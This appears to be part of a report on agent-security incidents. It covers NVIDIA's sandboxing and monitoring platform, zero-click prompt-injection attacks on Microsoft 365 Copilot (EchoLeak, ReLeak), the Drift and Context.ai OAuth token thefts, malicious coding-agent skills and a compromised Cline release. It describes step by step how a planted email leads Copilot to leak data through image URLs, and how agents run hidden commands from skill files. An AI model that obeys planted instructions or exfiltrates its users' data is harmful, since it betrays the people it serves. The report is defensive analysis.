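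| Connected | Work before release that uses approved services | A short-lived identity, masked data, limits on request rates and spending, full logs |
| Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access for the current task only, independent checks, human approval of high-impact actions |
| Adversarial | Runs with frontier models, models without guardrails, or red-team agents | No communication unless the policy allows it, automatic quarantine, the strongest isolation |

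The profiles describe jobs, so the same coding agent can fall under the isolated profile while it drafts a program and the production profile when it updates a live database. A red-team agent should rarely get production access, and NVIDIA wants any access it gets to be narrower than an ordinary agent's.

Reading real email without changing anything is a very common job for an office assistant, but it fits none of the profiles well. The assistant does not work with masked data, in which software has hidden the sensitive details, and it does not change live systems. It can still leak everything it reads, so a cautious deployer would apply the production controls to it.

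### The Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after a summer in which AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, an optional monitor that runs on separate hardware. That hardware is NVIDIA's BlueField-4 chip, a data processing unit that handles a server's network traffic (NVIDIA, 2026). In NVIDIA's own server design, the chip sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model, so every request for the agent's next step must pass through it. Sentry can cut off an agent that tries to leave its boundaries.

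Monitoring agents from separate hardware helps with the kernel flaws that the January guidance did not resolve. An agent that escapes its sandbox through such a flaw may gain control of the computer it runs on, including any monitoring software there, but a monitor on another chip would still detect the traffic.

NVIDIA names five principles behind the design:

- People can verify the policy.
- Enforcement happens outside the agent's environment.
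- The operator controls the path to the model.
- An agent's authority depends on how visible its reasoning is.
- Laboratories, enterprises and hardware providers share responsibility.

The company compares these measures to the sandboxes in web browsers, which made the internet safer. The comparison makes them look slightly more effective than they are, because a web page can usually do its job without access to the rest of the computer, whereas a deployer gives an agent access to company systems so that it will use them.

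Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, said that "from what we know" the platform "could have stopped the breach" of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents if laboratories had used it when evaluating models (Chan and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue*). This is plausible, but NVIDIA has not published a test that reproduces the incident. The company advertises that Sentry can quarantine an agent in milliseconds, but a deployer would also need to know how often it recognises a breach and how often it stops an agent that has done nothing wrong.

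More than 100 organisations backed the launch. Mascellino writes that they are "working with" the platform, while ABC News' version of the Associated Press story (2026) says they are "using" it. The partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX, but ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google were not on the list. On 1 December NVIDIA named ten adopters of OpenShell, including IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow. These lists show that large suppliers take the approach seriously, but they are little evidence of how many agents run inside OpenShell or how well it has held up against attackers.

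### What isolation leaves open

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called the platform a "step in the right direction", but asked what a good security policy for it would be. Boitano says developers can formally verify that an agent has enough authority for its job and no more, but somebody first has to state what the job requires. An overly strict policy would stop the agent from doing useful work.

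Trend Micro raised another objection soon after OpenShell's release in March. It praised the isolation but argued that isolating a workload does not determine whether one agent should trust another. Suppose an agent that reads customers' email asks a billing agent to issue a refund. The policy allows the two to communicate, so OpenShell lets the message through. It cannot tell whether the company owes the customer money or a stranger's email planted the request. Trend Micro compares relying on isolation to solve this problem to expecting a network firewall to prevent SQL injection.

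Trend Micro cites a scan of more than 9,000 servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 36.7 per cent had a flaw that can let an outsider make the server send requests on their behalf. VentureBeat reports the same percentage, but for vulnerabilities in general and from a scan of over 7,000 servers, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

NVIDIA's ceilings on subagents partly address the objection. If the billing agent can refund at most £50 without a person's approval, a planted request costs at most £50 each time, whoever wrote it. But the ceiling doesn't establish whether a refund is legitimate, and many small refunds can add up. Trend Micro also finds no defence in NemoClaw against the delayed attacks that persistent memory allows. VentureBeat examined products that five security vendors announced for NVIDIA's agent software in March and found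 that none fully solved either problem.

Trend Micro sells security too, and it recommends an additional layer that inspects what an agent's tool calls mean. Its enterprise business, TrendAI, is also one of NVIDIA's partners on OpenShell, so the company gains if customers adopt OpenShell and also if they decide that OpenShell is not enough. Its objection still holds, because NVIDIA itself lists untrusted data that redirects an agent, and mistakes that spread from agent to agent, among the common gaps in today's systems.

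### From NVIDIA's tests to other deployers

The four failures concern who may use an agent, what it can run, where it can connect and which secrets it can read. Every organisation that deploys agents has to decide these things, and none of them involves chips. NVIDIA says the patterns apply to any agent. The reasoning for this claim is strong, but the published evidence is weaker.

NVIDIA assessed "multiple" agents and describes what it typically saw in the exploitable ones, but it gives no counts for either group. Its description therefore doesn't show how common the four faults were across all the agents it tested. If it tested 50 and exploited 45, most of which had all four faults, the faults would be close to universal. If it exploited only five, they might affect one agent in ten.

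Most of the agents Nvidia tested were also connected to chat, which probably explains why missing access control came first. Many people can reach an agent in an office chat, while a coding agent on a laptop usually takes orders from one developer. The January guidance on coding agents covered networks, files and secrets, but not access to the agent. An assistant with a few fixed tools may likewise have no way to run code. The four failures therefore work better as a checklist than as a description of the average agent.

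NVIDIA's commercial interest goes beyond any one product. It has resisted calls to slow AI development, and argues that technical guardrails can keep agents under control. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, notes that using AI to monitor AI will also increase demand for chips. In December NVIDIA advertised hardware that runs security companies' agent-monitoring models up to 20 times faster. Running these models faster does not make them a boundary, and NVIDIA's own Red Team had warned against relying on them as the main defence. Advertising the hardware is consistent with that warning if the monitors only ever tighten an agent's limits.

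The Red Team's advice is less tied to NVIDIA's sales than this might suggest. The team names Docker, a widely used tool from another company, and ordinary virtual machines as alternatives to OpenShell for isolation. David C at the National Cyber Security Centre, who has no product to sell, also assumes that a model may follow an attacker's instructions.

NVIDIA's remedy may spread more slowly than the problem. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint welcomed the platform but said that most businesses probably do not run AI on NVIDIA's infrastructure in a way that would let them use it (Alspach, 2026, *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security*). This limit applies mainly to Sentry, which needs a particular chip, since developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel systems. A company without NVIDIA hardware can still act on all four findings with a login system, a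 virtual machine, a firewall and a secrets manager.

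## Microsoft 365 Copilot: a data leak that needed no click

A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can apply little of NVIDIA's advice by itself, because Microsoft runs the model, the harness and the servers. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarises email, drafts documents and uses a company's own files to answer questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Copilot then belonged to the generation before coding agents, and could search and write but could not send an email on its own.

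On 11 June 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, disclosed a flaw in Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could steal company data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. Security specialists call this a zero-click attack.

### From an unread email to a leak

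Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches the company's data for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, lists the places Copilot searches, which include the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send a message to the mailbox it searches.

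Suppose a sales manager asks Copilot what the company has promised a customer. Copilot's search returns the contract, some internal messages and an email that an attacker sent last week. All of this goes into one prompt, and the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. It picks out sensitive information from the rest of the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. The manager's browser loads the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

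Copilot therefore needed no tool for sending data, because displaying its answer was enough to leak it. Willison counted EchoLeak as another case that met his three conditions for data theft. Of the three, a deployer would most easily have overlooked the way for data to get out, because nothing in Copilot's list of tools could send a file to a stranger.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the page displaying the answers could load images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past all three. Ravia attributes the classifier's failure partly to a shortage of good training examples. The list of approved addresses was a form of egress control, but it included Microsoft's own services, and the data left through one of those. Such a list gives little protection if any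 service on it will forward a request elsewhere.

The attack could take only what was in Copilot's context, which consisted of the conversation so far, the passages it had retrieved and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It also worked only if Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email. Aim's test email came up for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many emails a real attacker would have had to send.

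### Why the employee and the access rules could not stop it

Companies train their staff not to open strange attachments or click on strange links. The sales manager in the example did neither. The attack only needed the manager to ask Copilot about work, which is what the company pays for Copilot to help with. There was also little to notice afterwards. The attacker could keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, and Reddy and Gujral write that the leak would have looked to the victim like a broken link or image.

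Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack either. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames the default configuration, but Microsoft chose that configuration. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. If those options arrived with the fix, customers could not have used them earlier.

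Ordinary access rules did not help because nobody broke them. The manager had the right to read the contract, the internal messages and every email in the mailbox, and Copilot read them on the manager's behalf with the same permissions. The attacker never logged in or opened a company file, so an auditor reviewing that day's access would have found all of it legitimate.

Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. In the six agencies' example, the malicious insider could talk to the agent directly, and NVIDIA's remedy is an agent that responds only to named users. Copilot's customers already had that restriction, but it did not stop this attack because the attacker's request was in text that Copilot read.

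An access rule determines who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, recommends adding information flow control, which labels data by its source and restricts where labelled data may go. An information flow rule might let Copilot read the contract but block anything in it from going to an outside address.

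A model mixes everything in its prompt, so the software cannot tell which words of an answer came from which document. A cautious system would have to treat the whole answer as confidential and possibly influenced by an outsider. It could then show the answer as plain text, without images or links. That would have blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out, and for most questions the employee would hardly notice the difference.

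Reddy and Gujral would go further and never put outside email inline with internal documents in the same prompt. This addresses the problem closer to its source, but it restricts what Copilot can do. An employee who asks which contract a supplier's email refers to needs Copilot to read both. They also suggest labelling outside text and instructing the model not to obey it, which restricts Copilot less but is a weaker defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such markings.

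### An old idea in a widely used product

The idea behind EchoLeak was more than two years old when Aim disclosed the vulnerability. Early prompt injections mostly came from a chatbot's own users, who typed instructions that overrode the developer's. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from material that the system retrieves. In the example that Reddy and Gujral cite, hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its rules. This meant that anybody who could write something the chatbot might read could attack it, not just its user.

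Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, but Willison described it as an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in "a dozen different products". Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He says earlier demonstrations needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could extract only certain data, and EchoLeak had neither restriction. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but only the researchers are known to have carried it out.

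### Severity, the fix and the question of victims

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft did some initial work by April and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) notes that Aim published the details only after the full fix was in place.

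Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which is critical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, which is high. Microsoft and the NVD agree that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. It is somewhat unusual for a supplier to rate its own flaw more severely than an outside body does, and Microsoft's higher score counters any suspicion that Aim, which sells protection against these attacks, had exaggerated the danger.

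INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes EchoLeak as command injection, a familiar fault in which a program runs a stranger's text as a command. The usual fixes for command injection do not work for a language model, for the reason David C gave about SQL injection.

Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, and no victim has come forward. But customers would have found this hard to check themselves. The stolen data would have left in a request to a Microsoft address, which would presumably have looked like ordinary traffic in an office that uses Microsoft software.

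### Whether the supplier's fix closes the matter

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public heard of it, and the fix reached every customer at once. With ordinary software, many companies take months to install a patch, which gives criminals time to exploit the flaw. A customer could reasonably conclude that EchoLeak was Microsoft's problem and that Microsoft dealt with it.

In June 2026, researchers at Varonis, a data-security company, disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in the enterprise version of Copilot. The victim had to click one link, which led to a real Microsoft address and which phishing filters were unlikely to flag, according to *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026). Attackers could have reached emails, meeting details and company files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that they could also have reached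 the one-time codes that services send to confirm a login, so they might have used the leak to get into other accounts. In August, researchers at Rubrik described how a single Word document broke out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Knight, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*).

The closest parallel to EchoLeak is *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, which describes three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works in the team that found EchoLeak, and that team became part of Cato Networks when the company bought Aim in September 2025. All three attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question. They differ in how the data gets out, as *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains. One used an image that Microsoft's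 Bing service fetched. Another had Copilot save a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background processing later followed. The last used Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that runs small programs in a sandbox. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) notes that the sandbox's documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

| Flaw | Made public | What the employee had to do | Severity score | Fixed |
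|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Ask Copilot a question | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click a link | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | 8.6 (Microsoft) | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved documents | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | Not reported | 11 November 2026 |
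| ReLeak, images | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | Not reported | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft's 2025 fix stopped EchoLeak, but eighteen months later an outsider could still give Copilot instructions by email. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected prompts blocked none of the three attacks. That continued weakness counts against Microsoft, whereas a list of later flaws doesn't by itself prove that the first fix failed. New vulnerabilities turn up regularly in every large program, and researchers look hard at Copilot because so many companies use it. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made", though it sells security products, as do Varonis and Rubrik.

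Copilot had meanwhile gained new abilities to work with files and code, and two of the three ReLeak exits depended on them. By late 2026 it therefore had one of the traits of a coding agent, along with the risk NVIDIA ranked highest for impact, though it still looked like an office assistant to its users. Microsoft can close each exit as researchers find it, but it will create more if it keeps adding features.

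The objection also leaves out the time before a fix. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft took four to seven weeks to repair the code interpreter and 12 to 16 weeks for the images. With EchoLeak, about four months passed between the report and the full fix. Customers did not know about the flaws during these periods, because a public warning would also have shown attackers where to look. As far as anyone knows, no attacker used any of the ReLeak flaws either. But until the fixes arrived, a customer's only protection was any limits it had already placed on Copilot.

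Some repairs also depend on customers installing updates. Customers don't have to do anything about another leak, described in Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. However, STAR Labs' (2026) record of a Copilot flaw from March 2026 lists security updates for apps, including Word for the iPhone and iPad. An employee who puts off updating a phone may stay exposed to such a flaw after Microsoft has issued the fix.

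These 2026 cases all concern one supplier, so they are weak evidence about how often other office assistants leak data. But Microsoft is not the only supplier with this design. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The feature then found sensitive data in the inbox and sent it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request left from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's computer, so even a company that monitored its own network closely might have recorded nothing.

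A customer cannot repair any of these products, but it can limit what a leak could expose. Copilot can read only what its user can read, but in many companies that is far more than the user needs, because someone shared a folder with the whole staff and forgot about it. If that folder holds the salary list, an outsider would have needed an employee's account to reach it before Copilot. With a flaw like EchoLeak, an email to any employee could be enough, provided Copilot retrieved the list for its answer. If the company restricts the folder to the five people in payroll, the email has to reach one of them. Their assistants can still leak the list, and permission settings cannot prevent that as long as payroll needs Copilot to work with it.

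## Salesloft Drift: one supplier's chat agent exposes its customers

In August 2025, attackers took data from companies that used Drift, a sales chat agent. They stole the access tokens that Drift's supplier, Salesloft, held for these companies and used them to copy the companies' records directly. Unlike the attacks on Copilot, this attack did not depend on a model following a stranger's instructions.

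Drift can appear as a small chat icon in the corner of a company's home page, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). It talks to visitors and tries to turn them into sales leads. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used it to let anyone on its website get in touch. Salespeople need the leads in their own records, so companies typically connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep details of customers, sales and support requests. Salesloft, which bought Drift in February 2024, offered connections to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*.

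### How a customer connects Drift to its own systems

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the page where the company posts security notices, gives the steps for connecting Drift to Salesforce. An administrator opens Drift's settings, chooses Salesforce, clicks to connect an account, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift a token under a standard called OAuth. Drift stores the token and presents it with each later request, so it does not need to learn the password.

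OAuth commonly uses two tokens. An access token gives software access to the account, usually for a limited time, and a refresh token lets the software obtain a new access token without anyone logging in again. Drift can therefore file a lead when no administrator is logged in. For some other services, the customer creates an API key, a credential for programs, and gives it to Drift. The key often works until someone cancels it.

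A token permits whatever the customer approved when connecting the agent, within the rights of the account that approved it. Suppose an administrator gives a chat agent full access because that is the quickest way to get it running. The agent only needs to look up customers and add leads, but its token may also open every support ticket the company has received. A thief who copies the token gets the same access. Passwords and one-time login codes don't stop the thief, because the administrator already supplied them when setting up the connection.

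Salesloft held these tokens for many customers in Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

### What the attacker took

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, to investigate. Mandiant dated the first suspicious activity to 22 March 2025. Between then and June, the attacker used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, to download code and add a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain in its September update how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary mentions the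 use of GitHub access tokens, but not where the attacker found them.

Google's threat researchers report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the theft from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases from Salesforce, then searched them for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as AWS and Snowflake. The researchers think the attacker mainly wanted these credentials.

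Cloudflare published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on 12 August. Two days later, the attacker spent hours learning how the company's support system worked and how much data it would release at a time. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

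Support tickets can contain credentials because customers with a technical problem sometimes paste in a key or a log file. Cloudflare does not ask its customers to do this, but it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. If the attacker had used a token before Cloudflare replaced it, the breach would have spread from Salesloft to Cloudflare and then to a Cloudflare customer that might never have heard of Drift.

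On 9 August the attacker also used another product, Drift Email, to read email in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. Elastic had investigated because it knew it used Drift, not because anyone had notified it that it was affected.

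### How many organisations

The figure of more than 700 organisations comes from Austin Larsen of Google's threat team, who described them as "potentially impacted". Trend Micro's *Domino Effect* and other later accounts leave out "potentially". The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that they were affected. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

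These figures measure different things. The count of 22 is a minimum because many companies never announce a breach. Google's estimate may include organisations whose tokens the attacker held but never used, and Google did not revise it after learning that the theft extended beyond Salesforce. Hundreds of organisations probably had to investigate, but the number that lost data is not public.

The attacker's identity is also unknown. Members of a Telegram channel claimed responsibility for the attack, but Larsen told Krebs on Security (2025) that they seemed to know only what the press had reported.

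### Revoking the tokens

Revoking the Drift tokens took more than two weeks in all, although a company can revoke a token in seconds once it knows that it should. It took this long because several parties controlled the connections and the public learned the extent of the theft in stages. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* and the notices from Google and Salesloft give the sequence of events.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
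|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | All access and refresh tokens between Drift and Salesforce |
| 27 August | Salesforce | The Drift connection itself |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Every other Salesloft connection |
| By 28 August | Google | Tokens for Drift Email, and the link between Drift and Google Workspace |
| By 5 September | Salesloft | All affected OAuth tokens, by changing the keys behind them; Drift then went offline |
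| Left to each customer | Customers | API keys they had created themselves |

The thefts from Salesforce stopped after the first step. But in its notice that day, Salesloft mentioned only "a security issue" and, as Krebs on Security observed, did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. It also told customers who did not use Salesforce that they were not affected, which turned out to be wrong. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August, six days after attackers took its data.

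The notice asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs to 5 September, so anyone who reconnected promptly may have put a new token into a system the attacker could still reach. There is no report that the attacker used such a token. Salesloft brought Drift back on 16 September and gradually restored its connections to other services.

Customers could have limited the theft by having Salesforce accept Drift's token only from Drift's own network addresses. The stolen token would then have been useless from anywhere else. Salesloft says that Drift's traffic should come only from known addresses, and the attacker connected from others. Sandboxing Drift would have made no difference, because the attacker did not go through the agent. Egress control on a customer's own network would not have helped either, because the data went from Salesforce's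 servers to the attacker's.

A customer with good logs and a list of Drift's addresses could have noticed the unfamiliar ones, so the claim by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, that victims "could not detect the breach" is a little too strong. But probably few companies watch a sales chatbot that closely, and even Cloudflare, which sells security services, did not catch the breach until its suppliers called.

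Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its outside connections every week, which limits how long a stolen token works. But the attacker finished with Cloudflare in five days, and a new token is no safer if the supplier stores it in the same compromised system. Old connections need attention too, because one victim Mandiant found may have been a former Drift customer, although Mandiant had not confirmed this when CyberScoop reported it. Workday, another Drift customer, disconnected the app, invalidated its tokens and then checked which of its own suppliers used Drift.

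### Whether token theft is an agent-security incident

During the same month, Salesforce changed the settings of its own AI agents to protect against prompt injection. The agents would now require confirmation before actions such as resetting a password. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not have stopped someone who held Drift's token, because they did not need to go through an agent.

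This is the main reason to leave Drift out of a list of agent-security incidents. *Exploiting Authorization Sprawl Is the New Black* (Uren, 2025) treats it as a problem of rented software, in which attackers use stolen tokens to steal more tokens. A scripted chat window would have needed the same connection to save its leads. In November 2025 Salesforce revoked the tokens of another supplier, Gainsight, after a similar theft. BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances* attributes that theft to the Drift breach, but the two thefts are comparable whether or not that is right.

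*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued by the US standards agency NIST, asked for evidence only on new risks that come from the model inside an agent. It set aside chatbots that do not act autonomously, and risks that agents share with other software, such as authentication flaws. The Drift incident might fall outside that scope on both grounds. Salesloft itself used the name "AI Agents" for other products, which research sales prospects and personalise emails, and told customers that the incident did not affect those products.

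OWASP uses a broader definition of agent security risks. Sotiropoulos, who helps lead its work on agents, lists the exploitation of identity and access control among the new risks that agents bring. *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the security vendor Adversa AI, uses Drift to illustrate the OWASP category "Identity & Privilege Abuse". OWASP's 2026 report also covers a tampered software package that did its damage without deceiving a model, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

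Stolen credentials are an old risk that agents arguably make larger. An agent is more useful the more systems it can reach, and it has to reach them when nobody is there to log in, so somebody must store standing access for it. Suppose a supplier's product connects to one system at each of 500 companies, so the supplier holds 500 tokens. If the supplier turns the product into an agent that also uses email, calendars and shared files, it holds 2,000. A thief needs no new skill to steal the larger set, and each company loses more.

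The Drift incident supports this argument only in part. Drift could connect to dozens of services, but most of the known damage came through its connection to Salesforce, which sales software needed long before language models. The incident is therefore little evidence of how well models resist attack. It is still relevant to a deployer's assessment of agents, because a security team that tested Drift only for prompt injection could have approved it the week before the theft. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly advises companies to treat agents as highly trusted connections, with narrow permissions and continuous monitoring from the first day.

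The definition also affects the incident surveys, because a security chief whose company lost data through Drift could answer either yes or no to a question about "agent-related" incidents. Google's estimate suggests that several hundred security chiefs might have been in that position.

### Vercel: a token from a tool the company had not bought

A 2026 breach at Context.ai is a stronger example for the argument that agents make token theft worse. In June 2025 the company had released an office suite with AI agents that built documents and presentations and that users could also let act in their other applications. In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. Its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), published on 19 April, says that the intruder also probably took some users' OAuth tokens. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai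 around February.

One of those users worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to reach their Vercel account, and from there got into internal systems. The attacker then decrypted environment variables, the settings where Vercel's customers store things like database passwords and keys.

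Vercel describes the variables as "non-sensitive" because customers had not marked them as sensitive, but they could still contain credentials. It told the affected customers to replace any that did. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply-chain attack because it passed through Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers, later found a small number more, and closed the incident on 16 October. It warned that the compromise of Context.ai might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

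As far as either company has said, no model was at fault here either. But Context.ai's tokens were more closely connected to agents than Drift's, because the suite requested access to other applications so that its agents could work in them. The investigation at Context.ai in March also missed the stolen tokens. The company learned of them in April, partly from information from Vercel, so for about a month it did not warn the people whose tokens were at risk.

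Drift's customers had at least chosen Drift, and could look up what they had connected to it. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so a review of its suppliers would probably have missed the tool. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the point is useful to other companies. If an administrator must approve each outside application before it can connect to a work account, someone other than the person who wants the tool will see a request for full access.

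## Cline and Cursor: tampered coding tools reach developers' machines

Attackers stole customers' tokens from servers run by Drift and Context.ai. A coding agent usually runs on the developer's own computer, so a compromise at a supplier can reach that computer through software the developer installs. The agent then runs commands with the developer's permissions, and it follows instructions in files, plugins and packages that strangers may have written. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline. In October an attacker put a tampered extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

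### What steers a coding agent

A coding agent reads whatever is in the project it works on. Jha and colleagues list source files, configuration, error messages and, in many tools, instruction files among the things it reads. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, guides the agent for the whole session, for example by telling it to run the tests before submitting a change. A developer who copies a project from the internet also copies its instruction file, and the agent may follow it even if the developer has never opened it.

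Agents also install packages, the ready-made components from which most software is built. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can claim the unused names. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was designed to make Codex install a malicious package.

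A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with malicious skills. Two of the researchers work at Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers had begun to use coding agents. The team took 471 shell commands and had each of six language models write a harmless-looking skill around every command. They gave the resulting 2,826 skills to two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code.

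Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to run the hidden command about 96 per cent of the time and Qwen Code 72 to 74 per cent. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2 per cent of runs. When the command would have sent data out, Qwen Code tried to run it only 38.5 per cent of the time, while Gemini CLI tried 95.5 per cent of the time.

These rates measure attempts to run a command, not damage. The figure for Qwen Code is less reliable, because the three models that judged its runs agreed no more often than chance would predict. A developer also has to install the malicious skill before the attack can work. Yang and colleagues cite a study that examined 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630.

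That is a low rate, but companies have few ways to catch bad skills. At Transurban, skills come from public marketplaces, open-source projects that engineers copy, and colleagues on other teams. They rarely get the scanning and review that a company gives its software libraries. An engineer who would never add an unknown library to a product might well copy a skill because it looks like documentation.

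### Cline: an unwanted agent in an update

Cline is an open-source coding tool that developers can use inside an editor or from the command line. The command-line version is distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 there. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the program itself was unchanged from the previous version, and that the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an always-on agent, at the same time.

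Cline published a corrected version, 2.4.0, about eight hours later and revoked the token. By then the unauthorised release had more than 4,000 downloads, according to *Supply Chain Attack Secretly Installs OpenClaw for Cline Users* (2026). The number of people affected is probably lower, because automated build systems also download packages. Cline told users to update and to remove OpenClaw if they had not meant to install it. The attack did not affect Cline's code editor extensions.

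Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that nobody accessed users' data. But its claim that the installation "does not pose a security risk" goes too far. A company whose developers updated that morning may have acquired an agent without its security team knowing. Whoever held the token could also have shipped much more harmful software to the same machines.

### The agent that sorted Cline's issues

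The token was exposed because of another agent. In December 2025 Cline had set up Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent that read it could run commands. Lynch and Harang warned about this pattern, in which untrusted text passes through a model to a tool that acts on it.

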